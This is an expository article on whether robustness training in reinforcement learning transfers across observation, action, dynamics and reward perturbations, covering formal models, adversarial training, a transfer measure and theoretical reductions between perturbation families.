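# Transfer of robustness across perturbation types in reinforcement learning agents

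## Where perturbations enter and how transfer is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers often train agents in simulation, where sensors are exact, motors do what the program commands and physical constants stay fixed. An agent that did well in simulation can fail badly on a real machine when a sensor drifts or a load shifts.

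Robust reinforcement learning methods are meant to produce agents that keep working under such disturbances, but many prepare the agent for only one kind. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, a suite of more than sixty simulated tasks, partly blame this narrowness for the failures of robust agents in real conditions. According to *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), existing work also focuses more on corrupted observations than on disturbed actions.

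A deployed robot may meet any of these perturbations, so it matters whether training against one protects against the rest. Some researchers argue that the kinds of perturbation are mathematically related, so a single defence can cover several. Others argue that an agent becomes robust only to what it trained on, and still others that it has to train on several kinds together.

### The loop and its four points of entry

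At time step $t$, the environment is in state $s_t$. The agent receives an observation of that state, and its policy (the learned rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network) turns the observation into an action $a_t$. The environment then draws the next state $s_{t+1}$ from a transition function $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ and returns a reward $r_t$. The loop repeats from the new state.

Suppose a wheeled robot carries a crate down a corridor to a loading bay. A sensor measures the distance to the bay, a motor turns the wheels, and the crate's weight varies between trips. The robot earns reward for progress towards the bay. A disturbance can enter through the sensor, the motor, the crate's weight or the reward, and each of these four places defines a perturbation family.

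| Family | What changes | In the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The policy's input; the true state stays the same | The sensor reads 2.1 m when the bay is 2.0 m away |
| Action | The command, on its way from the policy to the environment | The policy commands 80% power and the motor receives 62% |
| Dynamics | The environment's response to a given state and executed action | The crate weighs 30 kg instead of 20 kg, so the same power gives less acceleration |
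| Reward | The feedback from which the agent learns | The training program credits progress that the robot never made |

Many papers call the first family "state perturbations", which is confusing, since the state is exactly what the adversary leaves alone.

Surveys differ in how they classify perturbations. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review of the field, divides perturbations to the dynamics into changes to the transition function and outside forces, and has no separate category for rewards. Gu and colleagues treat a falsified reward as a type of falsified observation. In *RobustRLlib*, a library that tests 17 robust algorithms, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) add delays in sensing or acting and changes of scene or goal to the usual four sources.

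Their settings also show how small the difference between perturbation families can be. A constant offset on every motor command counts as an action perturbation. A motor whose gear delivers 80% of its usual force counts as a dynamics perturbation, though multiplying every command by 0.8 would have nearly the same effect. An agent that trained on disturbed actions and copes with the weak gear therefore shows little transfer between families.

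### The standard models

The undisturbed loop is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the transition function $P$, a reward function $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ that gives later rewards less weight. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return, $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, write the robust version of this problem once for all four families:

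$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{U\in\mathcal{F}}\;J(\pi,U)$$

$U$ stands for the observed state, the executed action, the transition function or the reward function, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the uncertainty set, which contains the disturbances the agent must withstand. The inner minimum finds the worst disturbance in the set for a given policy, and the outer maximum picks the policy with the best worst case. Each family specifies $U$ differently.

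**Observation.** The usual model is the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP) of *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020). An adversary $\nu$ replaces the true state with a nearby false one:

$$\hat{s}_t=\nu(s_t),\quad \|\hat{s}_t-s_t\|\le\epsilon,\quad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat{s}_t),\quad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The policy acts on $\hat{s}_t$, but the environment transitions from $s_t$. The budget $\epsilon$ is the largest perturbation the adversary may apply at each step. With $\epsilon=0.1$ m, a robot 2.0 m from the bay can receive any reading from 1.9 m to 2.1 m.

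Small errors in an agent's observations can ruin an optimal policy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, built a small grid world with a target worth +1 and traps worth −1, and let an adversary shift the agent's reported position by one cell. The optimal policy reaches the target easily when the reports are true, but under this attack it repeatedly hit a trap. No neural network was involved, so the weakness lay in the policy itself. A policy with memory, computed by a planning program for the same adversary, recovered almost all of the reward.

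**Action.** Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined two models, both with a strength parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In the probabilistic action robust MDP (PR-MDP), the adversary's policy $\bar\pi$ takes over with probability $\alpha$:

$$\pi^{\text{mix}}(a\mid s)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha\,\bar\pi(a\mid s)$$

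In the noisy action robust MDP (NR-MDP), the adversary adds a bounded push to every action, so that the environment executes

$$\tilde{a}_t=(1-\alpha)\,a_t+\alpha\,\bar{a}_t$$

Suppose the robot's policy commands 0.8 (80% power forward), the adversary commands −1 (full reverse), and $\alpha=0.1$. Under the PR-MDP, the motor receives 0.8 on an average of nine steps out of ten and −1 on the other. Under the NR-MDP, it receives $0.9\times0.8-0.1\times1=0.62$ on every step. Tessler and colleagues compare the first case to a sudden shove and the second to a constant opposing force, such as extra weight. The second comparison suggests a link with the dynamics family.

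A PR-MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, meaning one that picks a fixed action in each state. In an NR-MDP, the agent may do better by randomising, because the adversary's perturbation combines with the agent's own action and a predictable action is easier to counter.

**Dynamics.** The robust MDP is the oldest of these models. Chen and colleagues write it as

$$\max_{\pi}\;\inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;J(\pi;P,r_0)$$

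where $\mathcal{P}$ is a set of possible transition functions and $r_0$ is the normal reward function. For the robot, $\mathcal{P}$ might hold one transition function for every crate weight from 10 to 30 kg. Xu and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard for an arbitrary set, which in practice rules out exact solutions at any size. Theorists therefore often assume a rectangular set, in which the worst case for each pair of state and action is independent of all the others. The price is realism. A rectangular adversary can make the crate weigh 30 kg at one point of the corridor and 10 kg at the next, whichever hurts more, and a policy that guards against this will tend to be overcautious.

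Deep reinforcement learning mostly uses a simpler approach, in which an adversary applies forces to the robot's body or varies a few physical parameters. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes varying a few parameters as often producing more plausible changes than letting an adversary intervene freely at every step.

**Reward.** Reward perturbations fit the same max-min formula, but they harm the agent during training. Once training has ended and the policy is fixed, it computes actions from observations, so falsifying the rewards changes neither the agent's actions nor its true return. In Gu and colleagues' version of the loop, the falsified state goes into the policy, whereas the falsified reward goes into the update of the policy. Robustness to reward perturbations therefore means learning good behaviour from bad feedback. The exceptions are agents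 that go on learning after deployment or whose policies take past rewards as an input. Chen and colleagues accordingly add Gaussian noise, uniform noise or a constant to the rewards during learning, all three of matched size, and then test the finished agent in an undisturbed environment.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training turns the max-min formula into a procedure. A second learned policy, the adversary, controls the perturbation and receives the negative of the agent's reward. Zhang and colleagues' version, called ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), repeats two phases:

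1. The adversary's weights stay frozen. The agent collects a batch of experience under attack and updates its policy to raise its return.
2. The agent's weights stay frozen. The adversary collects a batch of its own and updates its policy to lower that return.

For an observation attack, the adversary outputs a vector of errors, which the program clips to the budget and adds to the true state. The same loop works for other perturbation families if the program applies the adversary's output elsewhere. In Tessler and colleagues' algorithm, the output is an action, which the program mixes with the agent's. In RARL (robust adversarial reinforcement learning), a 2017 method for the dynamics family, it is a force on the robot's body. Zhang and colleagues alternated one agent update with one adversary update, while Tessler and colleagues settled on ten agent updates per adversary update for the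 PR-MDP and one for the NR-MDP.

However, the learning problem depends on the perturbation family. When a frozen adversary pushes the robot, the agent can treat the pushes as part of the dynamics, so it still faces an ordinary MDP. A frozen adversary that falsifies the sensor hides the true state, so the agent faces a partially observable MDP, which is harder and usually requires memory.

Zhang and colleagues tested agents on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. An agent trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, and no defence had a clean return (its total reward when nothing interferes) of 5,687. A learned observation adversary with a budget of 0.15 reduced this to −872 and made the robot walk the wrong way. The best defended agent combined ATLA with a memory network and a penalty on abrupt changes in the policy's output. It had a clean return of 5,359 and still earned 3,765 under the strongest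 attack they found.

### A measure of transfer

A cross-family test takes an agent trained against family $i$ and attacks it through family $j$. The return in such a test means little alone, since it depends on the task and on how damaging the attack is. Two other agents supply the scale. One is an undefended agent, $\pi_0$. The other is the matched agent, $\pi_j$, which trained against the very family that the test uses. If $R_j(\pi)$ is the return of an agent under attack $j$, the transfer from $i$ to $j$ is

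$$T_{i\to j}=\frac{R_j(\pi_i)-R_j(\pi_0)}{R_j(\pi_j)-R_j(\pi_0)}$$

The numerator is the cross-trained agent's gain over an undefended agent, and the denominator is the matched agent's gain. A value of 1 means full transfer, 0 means none, and a negative value means the training did harm. When $j$ is the reward family, the attack happens during learning, so $R_j$ is the clean return of an agent that learned from corrupted rewards.

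In a hypothetical example, an undefended robot scores 300 under a load attack and a robot trained against load changes scores 800. A third robot, trained against sensor errors, scores 400 under the same attack. Its transfer is $(400-300)/(800-300)=0.2$, so it has a fifth of the protection that direct training gives.

If this third robot had scored 900 against its own sensor adversary, a paper that compared only its two scores would report a 56% fall, from 900 to 400, and the reader would probably conclude that the defence had failed. That fall reflects both the limits of the defence and the severity of the new attack, and it hides the 100 points of protection that carried over. A small fall can mislead in the opposite direction. A robot that scores 310 against its own adversary and 250 under the load attack is down only 19%, yet its transfer is −0.1, and it would have been better off with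 no adversarial training.

Percentages also depend on where the task's designer set zero on the return scale. Adding 1,000 to every return in the first example shrinks the 56% fall to 26%, while the transfer stays at 0.2.

The measure's biggest weakness is its dependence on the matched agent, since transfer can be high simply because the matched defence was poor. On Ant, ATLA without the memory network and the penalty scored 33 under the strongest attack, a gain of 905 over the undefended agent. ATLA with both gained 4,637. A hypothetical agent from another family that gained 900 would have a transfer of 0.99 relative to the first version and 0.19 relative to the second.

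A weak attack can also make the ratio meaningless. Under plain random noise with the same budget of 0.15, the undefended Ant agent scored 5,261. An agent that Zhang and colleagues trained with the smoothness penalty alone scored 4,986, mainly because its clean return was lower. The matched gain is therefore negative, and well within the spread between episodes. Under the learned adversary, the same defended agent outscored the undefended one by more than 3,000 points.

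Another reason to report clean returns next to any transfer figure is that an agent that is better at the task overall will also tend to score higher under attack, and the formula counts this as protection. Tessler and colleagues found that action-robust training often raised returns even without perturbations.

Finally, the test should use an adversary adapted to the agent being tested, because one that learned to beat an undefended agent may miss another agent's weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues attacked each agent with hundreds of adversaries across six types of attack and kept the lowest return. They also trained 21 agents for each set-up and reported the one with median robustness, since a single training run can do well by chance.

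### Budgets have no common unit

Different types of perturbation have no common scale, so we cannot ask whether an agent withstands observation attacks better than dynamics attacks of the same size. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the observation noise has a standard deviation of 0.10 in the units of the sensor, the motor gear runs at 0.8 of its normal strength, and the push on the torso is 60 newtons. Even within one type of perturbation, a budget set for one robot does not carry over to another. Zhang and colleagues allowed observation errors of 0.05 on one task, 0.075 on another and 0.15 on two more.

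This problem also affects rankings of the perturbation families. In Chen and colleagues' tests with several simultaneous disturbances, dynamics changes did the most damage. In one of the two tasks, where a robot arm pushes an object, those changes multiplied the masses of the arm's links by factors from 0.03 to 32, while the sensor noise was an eighth of each reading's normal spread. With smaller mass changes and a noisier sensor, the ranking could well have been different.

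The units of the test family cancel in the transfer ratio because all three returns come from the same attack with the same budget, but the ratio still depends on the training budget. A robot trained against sensor errors of one centimetre may show no transfer to heavy crates because the errors were too small for it to learn anything, while one trained against errors of a metre may have learned to stand still. Transfer therefore depends on both the training and test budgets, and measuring it at a single pair of budgets can mislead.

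One remedy is to match budgets by damage, for example by setting each so that the undefended agent loses half of its clean return. This helps, but each budget then depends on the attack used to measure the damage. At the same budget of 0.15, Ant's return was 5,261 under random noise, 1,759 under an attack that pushes the policy's output as far as possible from its normal value, and −872 under the learned adversary.

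Researchers studying image classifiers faced the same problem earlier. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers against five types of image distortion, each over a range of budgets, and tested every classifier against every type. They chose each range so that training at the bottom would barely reduce accuracy on clean images, while an attack at the top would either substantially reduce the accuracy of even adversarially trained models or confuse a human viewer. They drew only conclusions that would hold however the budgets were rescaled.

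One such conclusion concerned elastic distortions, which warp an image as if it were printed on rubber. Training against strong warping generally raised accuracy under strong warping and lowered it under all the other attacks. This is negative transfer whatever units are used to compare the attacks. Similarly, if training the robot against sensor errors lowers its return with a heavy crate at every budget from gentle to severe, we can conclude that transfer is negative without deciding how many centimetres of sensor error are equivalent to a kilogram of load.

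## The case that the families reduce to one another

The argument that one defence can cover several families of perturbation rests on translating one family into another. For example, a false sensor reading does damage by causing a wrong action, so it can be treated as an action perturbation. Several of these translations are exact, and some come with computable guarantees. Each also has limits, which suggest where transfer will fail.

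### From action to dynamics

Suppose that the adversary in the PR-MDP, which takes over with probability $\alpha$, follows a fixed policy $\bar\pi$. If the agent commands $a$ in state $s$, averaging over the adversary's possible actions $b$ gives the distribution of the next state:

$$P_{\bar\pi}(s'\mid s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,P(s'\mid s,a)+\alpha\sum_b\bar\pi(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,b)$$

Averaging over the adversary's actions gives an ordinary transition function with no adversary in it. Suppose "forward" moves the robot one cell ahead and the adversary reverses the command with probability $\alpha=0.1$. A forward command then moves the robot ahead nine times in ten and back one time in ten. The agent cannot distinguish this adversary from a slippery floor with the same effect. The reward can be averaged in the same way if it depends on the executed action.

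Every adversary policy produces one such transition function, and together these functions form an uncertainty set. Tessler and colleagues proved that the best policy in the PR-MDP is also the best in the robust MDP over this set, which makes the PR-MDP a special case of the robust MDP. Their printed formula takes the worst transition function and the worst reward function from two separate sets. Read literally, this would let the adversary combine the reward of one action with the consequences of another. The equivalence therefore requires both functions to come from the same adversary policy.

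The NR-MDP, in which the environment executes $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha b$, allows the same averaging, but the structure of the uncertainty set matters more because the adversary must choose $b$ in each state before it sees the agent's action. Tessler and colleagues give an example with a single state, actions between −1 and 1, and a reward equal to the square of the executed action. With $\alpha=0.1$, if the agent always plays 1, the adversary plays −1 and the reward is $0.8^2=0.64$. If the agent flips a coin between 1 and −1, its average reward is at least 0.81 whatever the adversary does. In a fully rectangular set, the adversary could respond to each action separately and hold the agent to 0.64 again, so a robust MDP with that set would give the wrong value.

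A point mass shows how much change in the dynamics an action budget covers. Let the mass be 1, let the motor push it along a frictionless line with a force $u$ between −1 and 1, and let the adversary add a force $\delta$ of at most 0.1. The acceleration is $u+\delta$. Without an adversary, a body of mass $m$ would accelerate at $u/m$, so the adversary can imitate that mass by choosing

$$\delta=u\left(\frac{1}{m}-1\right)$$

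At full force, the budget allows this as long as $1/m$ is between 0.9 and 1.1, or masses from about 0.91 to 1.11. If the reward depends on the motion and not on the commanded force, a deterministic policy that guarantees some return against every such adversary therefore guarantees at least that return for every mass in this range.

The NR-MDP with $\alpha=0.1$ covers a different range, because its adversary also reduces the agent's command by a tenth. When the agent commands full force, the executed force lies between 0.8 and 1, which corresponds to masses from 1 to 1.25. The range doesn't include masses below 1, because the executed force can't exceed 1.

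Covering larger changes this way requires a larger adversary budget. A body of half the mass accelerates twice as fast under the same force, so to imitate it the adversary needs a budget of 1, which lets it apply as much force as the motor. An adversary that strong can cancel every command, so no policy can achieve anything against it, even though a robot of half the mass is easy enough to control.

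Raising the adversary's budget does not help against a force that the motor could not have produced. Suppose the mass moves on a plane, the motor acts only forwards and backwards, and a gust blows from the side. The adversary cannot cause any sideways acceleration by changing the command, so training on disturbed actions does not protect against the gust at all. The same is true of the PR-MDP in general. Its transition functions only mix the effects of available actions, so an outcome that no action can cause has probability zero in all of them. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot handle every worst case. They regard this as a trade-off for convenience, since the user sets one number, $\alpha$, instead of specifying an uncertainty set.

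The guarantee also does not hold in reverse. An agent trained on every mass from 0.91 to 1.11 has no guarantee against the action adversary, which can push with a force of 0.1 even when the motor is off. Changing the mass cannot reproduce that push, because a body with no force on it does not accelerate, whatever its mass.

### From observation to action

When a policy and an observation adversary are both fixed, together they act as a single policy. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that acts on false observations as equivalent to one that sees the true observations but follows a different, adversarial policy. An observation attack therefore amounts to replacing the action $\pi(s)$ with $\pi(\hat s)$, and the question is how far apart these two actions can be.

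The answer depends on how steeply the policy's output changes with its input. A deterministic policy has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. With an observation budget of $\epsilon$,

$$\|\pi(\hat s)-\pi(s)\|\le L\,\|\hat s-s\|\le L\epsilon$$

An action adversary with a budget of $L\epsilon$ can thus copy any observation adversary by adding the difference $\delta(s)=\pi(\nu(s))-\pi(s)$ to the agent's action. It also has other options, so it does at least as much damage:

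$$\min_{\|\nu(s)-s\|\le\epsilon}J(\pi\circ\nu)\;\ge\;\min_{\|\delta(s)\|\le L\epsilon}J(\pi+\delta)$$

The left side is the policy's worst return under observation attack, and the right side is its worst return under action attack. Any minimum return guaranteed under action attack is therefore also guaranteed under observation attack.

Suppose the delivery robot's sensor can be wrong by 0.1 m and its commands run from −1 (full reverse) to 1 (full forward). With $L=2$, the sensor error changes the command by at most 0.2. With $L=20$, the bound is 2.0, the whole range of commands, so the policy can go from full reverse to full forward within 0.1 m. The guarantee is then empty, because an action adversary with that budget can choose any command. Conversely, a policy with a guarantee for an action budget of 0.1 is safe from sensor errors of up to 5 cm if $L=2$ and 5 mm if $L=20$.

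*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* has a related bound for policies that randomise. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The loss in return under the strongest observation attack is at most

$$2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}\;\max_{s,\hat s}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

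where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. The constant is large. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, it is about 19,800, while no policy can lose more than 100. The bound is therefore informative only if a false reading changes the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point.

Action training does not itself keep $L$ small. Its adversary changes the policy's output at the true state, and the training objective never compares the policy's outputs at neighbouring states. Action training can even favour steep policies. Tessler and colleagues' proof shows that an optimal PR-MDP policy picks, in each state, the action with the highest value under the robust value function. If that value is linear in the action, the best action is an extreme one, and the policy jumps from full forward to full reverse at some boundary. $L$ is infinite there, so an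 agent can be optimally robust to disturbed actions even though the bound gives no guarantee for a one-millimetre sensor error.

### From reward to dynamics

A false reward becomes a change in the dynamics if we write the latest reward into the state. Let the new state be the pair $(s,\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the reward the agent has just received. Its transition function is

$$\tilde P(s',\rho'\mid s,\rho,a)=P(s'\mid s,a)\;q(\rho'\mid s,a,s')$$

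and the agent simply collects $\rho'$. Normally $q$ returns the true reward. An adversary that falsifies rewards changes $q$ and leaves $P$ alone. If the robot advances 0.3 m and the training program credits it with 0.5 m, the new state is (1.7 m, 0.5) where it should have been (1.7 m, 0.3). This is a small step from standard notation, since formulations such as that in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) already let the reward depend on the next state.

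The translation is correct, but it gives almost no protection. Suppose the adversary can raise or lower every reward by up to 0.01, and $\gamma=0.99$. The worst case for any policy is that every reward falls by 0.01, which lowers the return by $0.01/(1-0.99)=1$. All policies lose the same amount, so robust planning chooses the same policy as ordinary planning.

The calculation assumes that the planner knows the true rewards and guards against deviations from them. But reward perturbations do their harm during learning, when the agent has only the falsified rewards to learn from. Robustness to heavy crates gives it no way to tell which rewards are false. Zhang and colleagues compare reward perturbations to poisoned data in supervised learning.

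### Several attacks at once

The families unify most completely in the attacker's problem. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides each time step into four moments: the environment enters a state, the agent receives an observation, the environment receives an action, and the agent receives a reward. At each moment, the attacker may replace the true item with another from an allowed set. If the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker's problem is an ordinary MDP whose state records what has happened so far within the time step. This one model covers attacks on the state, observation, action and reward in any combination, because allowing only the true item at a given moment rules out that type of attack. If the number of possible rewards is finite, the attacker can compute its best attack in polynomial time.

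Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved a counterpart for the defender. They studied teams of cooperating agents, each with a partial view of the environment, but the idea is easier to follow with one agent. An observation attacker $f$ turns the normal observation $o$ into $\tilde o$. The policy responds with an intended action $\hat a$, and an action attacker $g$ turns this into the executed action $\tilde a$. If both attackers stay fixed, we can absorb them into the environment:

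$$\tilde O(\tilde o\mid s)=\sum_o f(\tilde o\mid o)\,O(o\mid s),\qquad \tilde P(s'\mid s,\hat a)=\sum_{\tilde a}g(\tilde a\mid s,\hat a)\,P(s'\mid s,\tilde a)$$

Here $O(o\mid s)$ is the probability of observing $o$ in state $s$ when nobody interferes. The result is an ordinary decision problem with a different sensor and different dynamics, in which every policy has the same value as it has under attack in the original problem. The values are equal because both problems have the same Bellman equation, and that equation has only one solution. It expresses the value of a state as the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

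In the theorem's printed transition formula, the environment receives the intended action, but in the last line of the proof it receives the executed one. The version above uses the executed action, as the definition of the attack requires. Because the reward also depends on the executed action, Lee and colleagues add that action to the state.

Suppose one attacker adds 0.1 m to the robot's distance readings and another turns a command of 0.8 into 0.62. Under the theorem, the two attacks can be treated as a biased sensor and a weak motor in the robot itself. Any standard algorithm can then train on the new problem, which is how Lee and colleagues train their teams.

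The equivalence depends on the attackers staying fixed, because an attacker that adapts to the agent's policy creates a new problem whenever that policy changes. Although the theorem combines both attacks into one problem, it places the action attack in the dynamics and the observation attack in the sensor.

### A false reading does not move the robot

We can try to push the observation attack into the dynamics as well. For a fixed policy, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* derives the transition function that the observation adversary faces when it reports $\hat s$ in place of $s$:

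$$\hat P_\pi(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

This formula includes the policy $\pi$, but the transition function for action attacks does not. A robust MDP needs an uncertainty set that stays the same for every policy, whereas under observation attack the set changes with the policy. If a robot ignores its sensor and always drives at 30% power, false readings have no effect, so the set contains only the normal dynamics. If the robot switches abruptly between forward and reverse based on its sensor, the set contains much worse dynamics. Zhang and colleagues warn against confusing the two settings.

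Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*, seem to contradict this. Their paper concerns robots with altered physical parameters, and an appendix describes state perturbation as a special case of transition perturbation. They write the next state as a prediction plus random noise, $f(s,a)+\eta$, and then add a bounded error $\beta$:

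$$s'=f(s,a)+\eta+\beta,\qquad\|\beta\|\le1$$

If $\beta$ is treated as a parameter of the dynamics, like mass and friction, a bound on $\beta$ defines an uncertainty set for the transition function. The algebra is right, but $\beta$ shifts the robot itself, and the robot's reading stays correct.

Suppose the robot's policy is to drive exactly the distance its sensor reports. If the robot is 2.0 m from the bay but the sensor reads 2.1 m, it drives 2.1 m and ends up 0.1 m inside the wall. If a shove has moved it back to 2.1 m, the sensor also reads 2.1 m, and the same command brings it exactly to the bay. The policy's input and output are the same in both cases, but the outcomes differ. The claim therefore holds for "state perturbation" as Zhang, Wang and Boedecker define it, but not for observation attacks.

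A constant sensor offset is an exception. Ignoring noise, if the reported state is $x=s+\beta$ with a fixed $\beta$, then the next reported state is $x'=f(x-\beta,a)+\beta$ and the reward is $r(x-\beta,a)$. The reported states therefore form an ordinary MDP with altered dynamics and rewards. If the offset varies unpredictably, the next reported state also depends on the current offset, which the agent does not know, and the reported states no longer form an MDP.

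McMahan and colleagues computed the difference on a ten-by-ten grid, where an agent has 20 steps to reach the far corner and pays a penalty of 20 each time it enters lava. The attacker could interfere only in two unmonitored regions at the edge. Without an attack, the best policy earned 3. An attack on the reported position reduced this to −100, while an attack that moved the agent itself reduced it only to 0. The second attack could move the agent into lava, but the agent could leave at once because it still knew where it was. An attack on the agent's actions reduced the score the most, to −160. This fits the earlier inequality, since an adversary that controls the actions directly can cause anything it could cause by misreporting the position.

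### Hidden information

Better control cannot make up for information that the agent never receives. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that approaches a crosswalk while an attacker edits the pedestrian out of the camera image. The safe action is to brake, but the edited image looks like an empty crossing. A policy that uses only the current image has to treat the two situations the same way, so it either stops at empty crossings or hits pedestrians who have been edited out. Training with weak brakes could help the car brake earlier for pedestrians it sees, but not for those missing from the image.

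Memory can help if the pedestrian was visible a moment earlier. The agent can keep a belief, which is a probability for each possible true state, and update it after each observation. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains how this turns a problem with hidden states into an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs. But there is a continuum of beliefs even when the original problem has only a few states, so standard dynamic programming cannot go through them one by one. A belief over two states is a single number between 0 and 1, while a belief over a thousand states has 999 free numbers. The update also requires the probability of each observation in each state. A fixed attacker has such probabilities, but an adversary that picks the worst report for each policy has none specified in advance.

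McMahan and colleagues' results on defence suggest that there is no fast way to turn every problem with observation attacks into an easier one without them. With observation attacks, even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard to compute. Without them, an agent that sees the true state can compute an optimal defence against a purely hostile attacker in polynomial time, provided the number of possible rewards is finite. A fast reduction from the first kind of problem to the second would therefore solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. However, the families do not divide exactly into hard and easy, because robust MDPs with arbitrary uncertainty sets are also NP-hard, and the easy cases involve an attacker that can choose afresh at every step.

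### No policy that is best everywhere

An ordinary MDP always has a policy that is at least as good as any other from every starting state, and so does the PR-MDP. Under observation attack, there may be no such policy among those without memory. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* proves this with an example that has three states in a ring and two actions, "stay" and "move". The reward is 1 for moving out of state 1 or staying in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary can report any state as any other.

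| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in states 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Flip a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

All values are returns under the strongest attack. Without an attack, the policy in the first row earns 100 from every state. The adversary makes its every action wrong by reporting state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when the agent is in any other state. The other three policies do not depend on the report, so the adversary cannot affect them.

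To earn 100 from state 2, the agent must stay regardless of the report. But a policy that always stays earns nothing from state 1, while flipping a coin earns 50 there. No policy is therefore best from all three states, and the designer has to decide which starting states matter more. This problem cannot be translated into an ordinary MDP with the same states and memoryless policies, because that MDP would have a policy that is best from every state.

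### One form of problem, different solutions

When two forms of problem are exactly equivalent, one algorithm can handle both if someone gives it the right uncertainty set for each, but one trained policy will not necessarily solve both. Similarly, one algorithm can find the shortest path through any city, but the best route through one city is of little use in another.

An agent that trains with a motor delivering 80% of the commanded force learns to command 1.25 times the force it needs. On a motor that delivers 120%, that agent produces 1.5 times the force it needs, while an agent trained on a normal motor would produce 1.2 times. Training on the weak motor therefore increases the error on the strong one, even though both problems are ordinary MDPs in the same family.

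In McMahan and colleagues' grid, by contrast, one policy is enough for every type of attack. The defended agent takes a path between the two unmonitored regions and never enters a place where the attacker can change its position, observations or actions. It still earns 3 under the strongest attack. A robot with a faulty sensor or motor cannot avoid the fault by taking a different path.

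## The case that entropy and smoothness protect against several families

Adversarial training needs a simulated attack. Some researchers avoid this by giving the policy or the value function (the expected return from each state) a general property, such as randomness or smoothness, that should help wherever a disturbance enters.

### The entropy bonus

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning pays the agent a bonus for unpredictable behaviour:

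$$J_\tau(\pi;r)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)+\tau\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\right],\qquad \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s))=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is 0 when the policy always picks the same action, and $\log n$ when it picks equally among $n$ actions. The temperature $\tau$ sets the weight of entropy relative to reward. If the delivery robot can pass a pillar equally well on either side, ordinary training may settle on one side, while the entropy bonus favours using both. An obstacle that later blocks the left side could stop a robot trained without the bonus every time, but it stops one trained with the bonus only about half the time.

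In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved two theorems that formalize this intuition, one for rewards and one for dynamics. Both assume $\tau=1$.

### The reward theorem

Suppose the agent trains on a reward $r$, but its true score comes from another reward $\tilde r$. An adversary picks $\tilde r$ from the set

$$\tilde{\mathcal R}(\pi)=\Big\{\tilde r:\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\log\sum_a e^{\,r(s_t,a)-\tilde r(s_t,a)}\Big]\le\kappa\Big\}$$

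where $\kappa$ is the adversary's budget for the whole episode. (With continuous actions, the inner sum becomes an integral.) The worst return over this set is

$$\min_{\tilde r\in\tilde{\mathcal R}(\pi)}\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big]=J_1(\pi;r)-\kappa$$

The published formula leaves out $\kappa$. This doesn't affect the choice of policy, because every policy loses the same $\kappa$. The best maximum-entropy policy therefore also has the best worst case.

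When an agent makes a single choice between two actions with training rewards of 2 and 1, the set contains the training reward only if $\kappa$ is at least $\log 2\approx0.69$. At $\kappa=\log 2$, the adversary can cut the first action's reward to about 1.31 if it raises the second's by enough. An agent that always takes the first action is therefore guaranteed only about 1.31. The maximum-entropy agent takes it 73% of the time and is guaranteed about 1.62, but it averages 1.73 instead of 2 when the training reward is correct.

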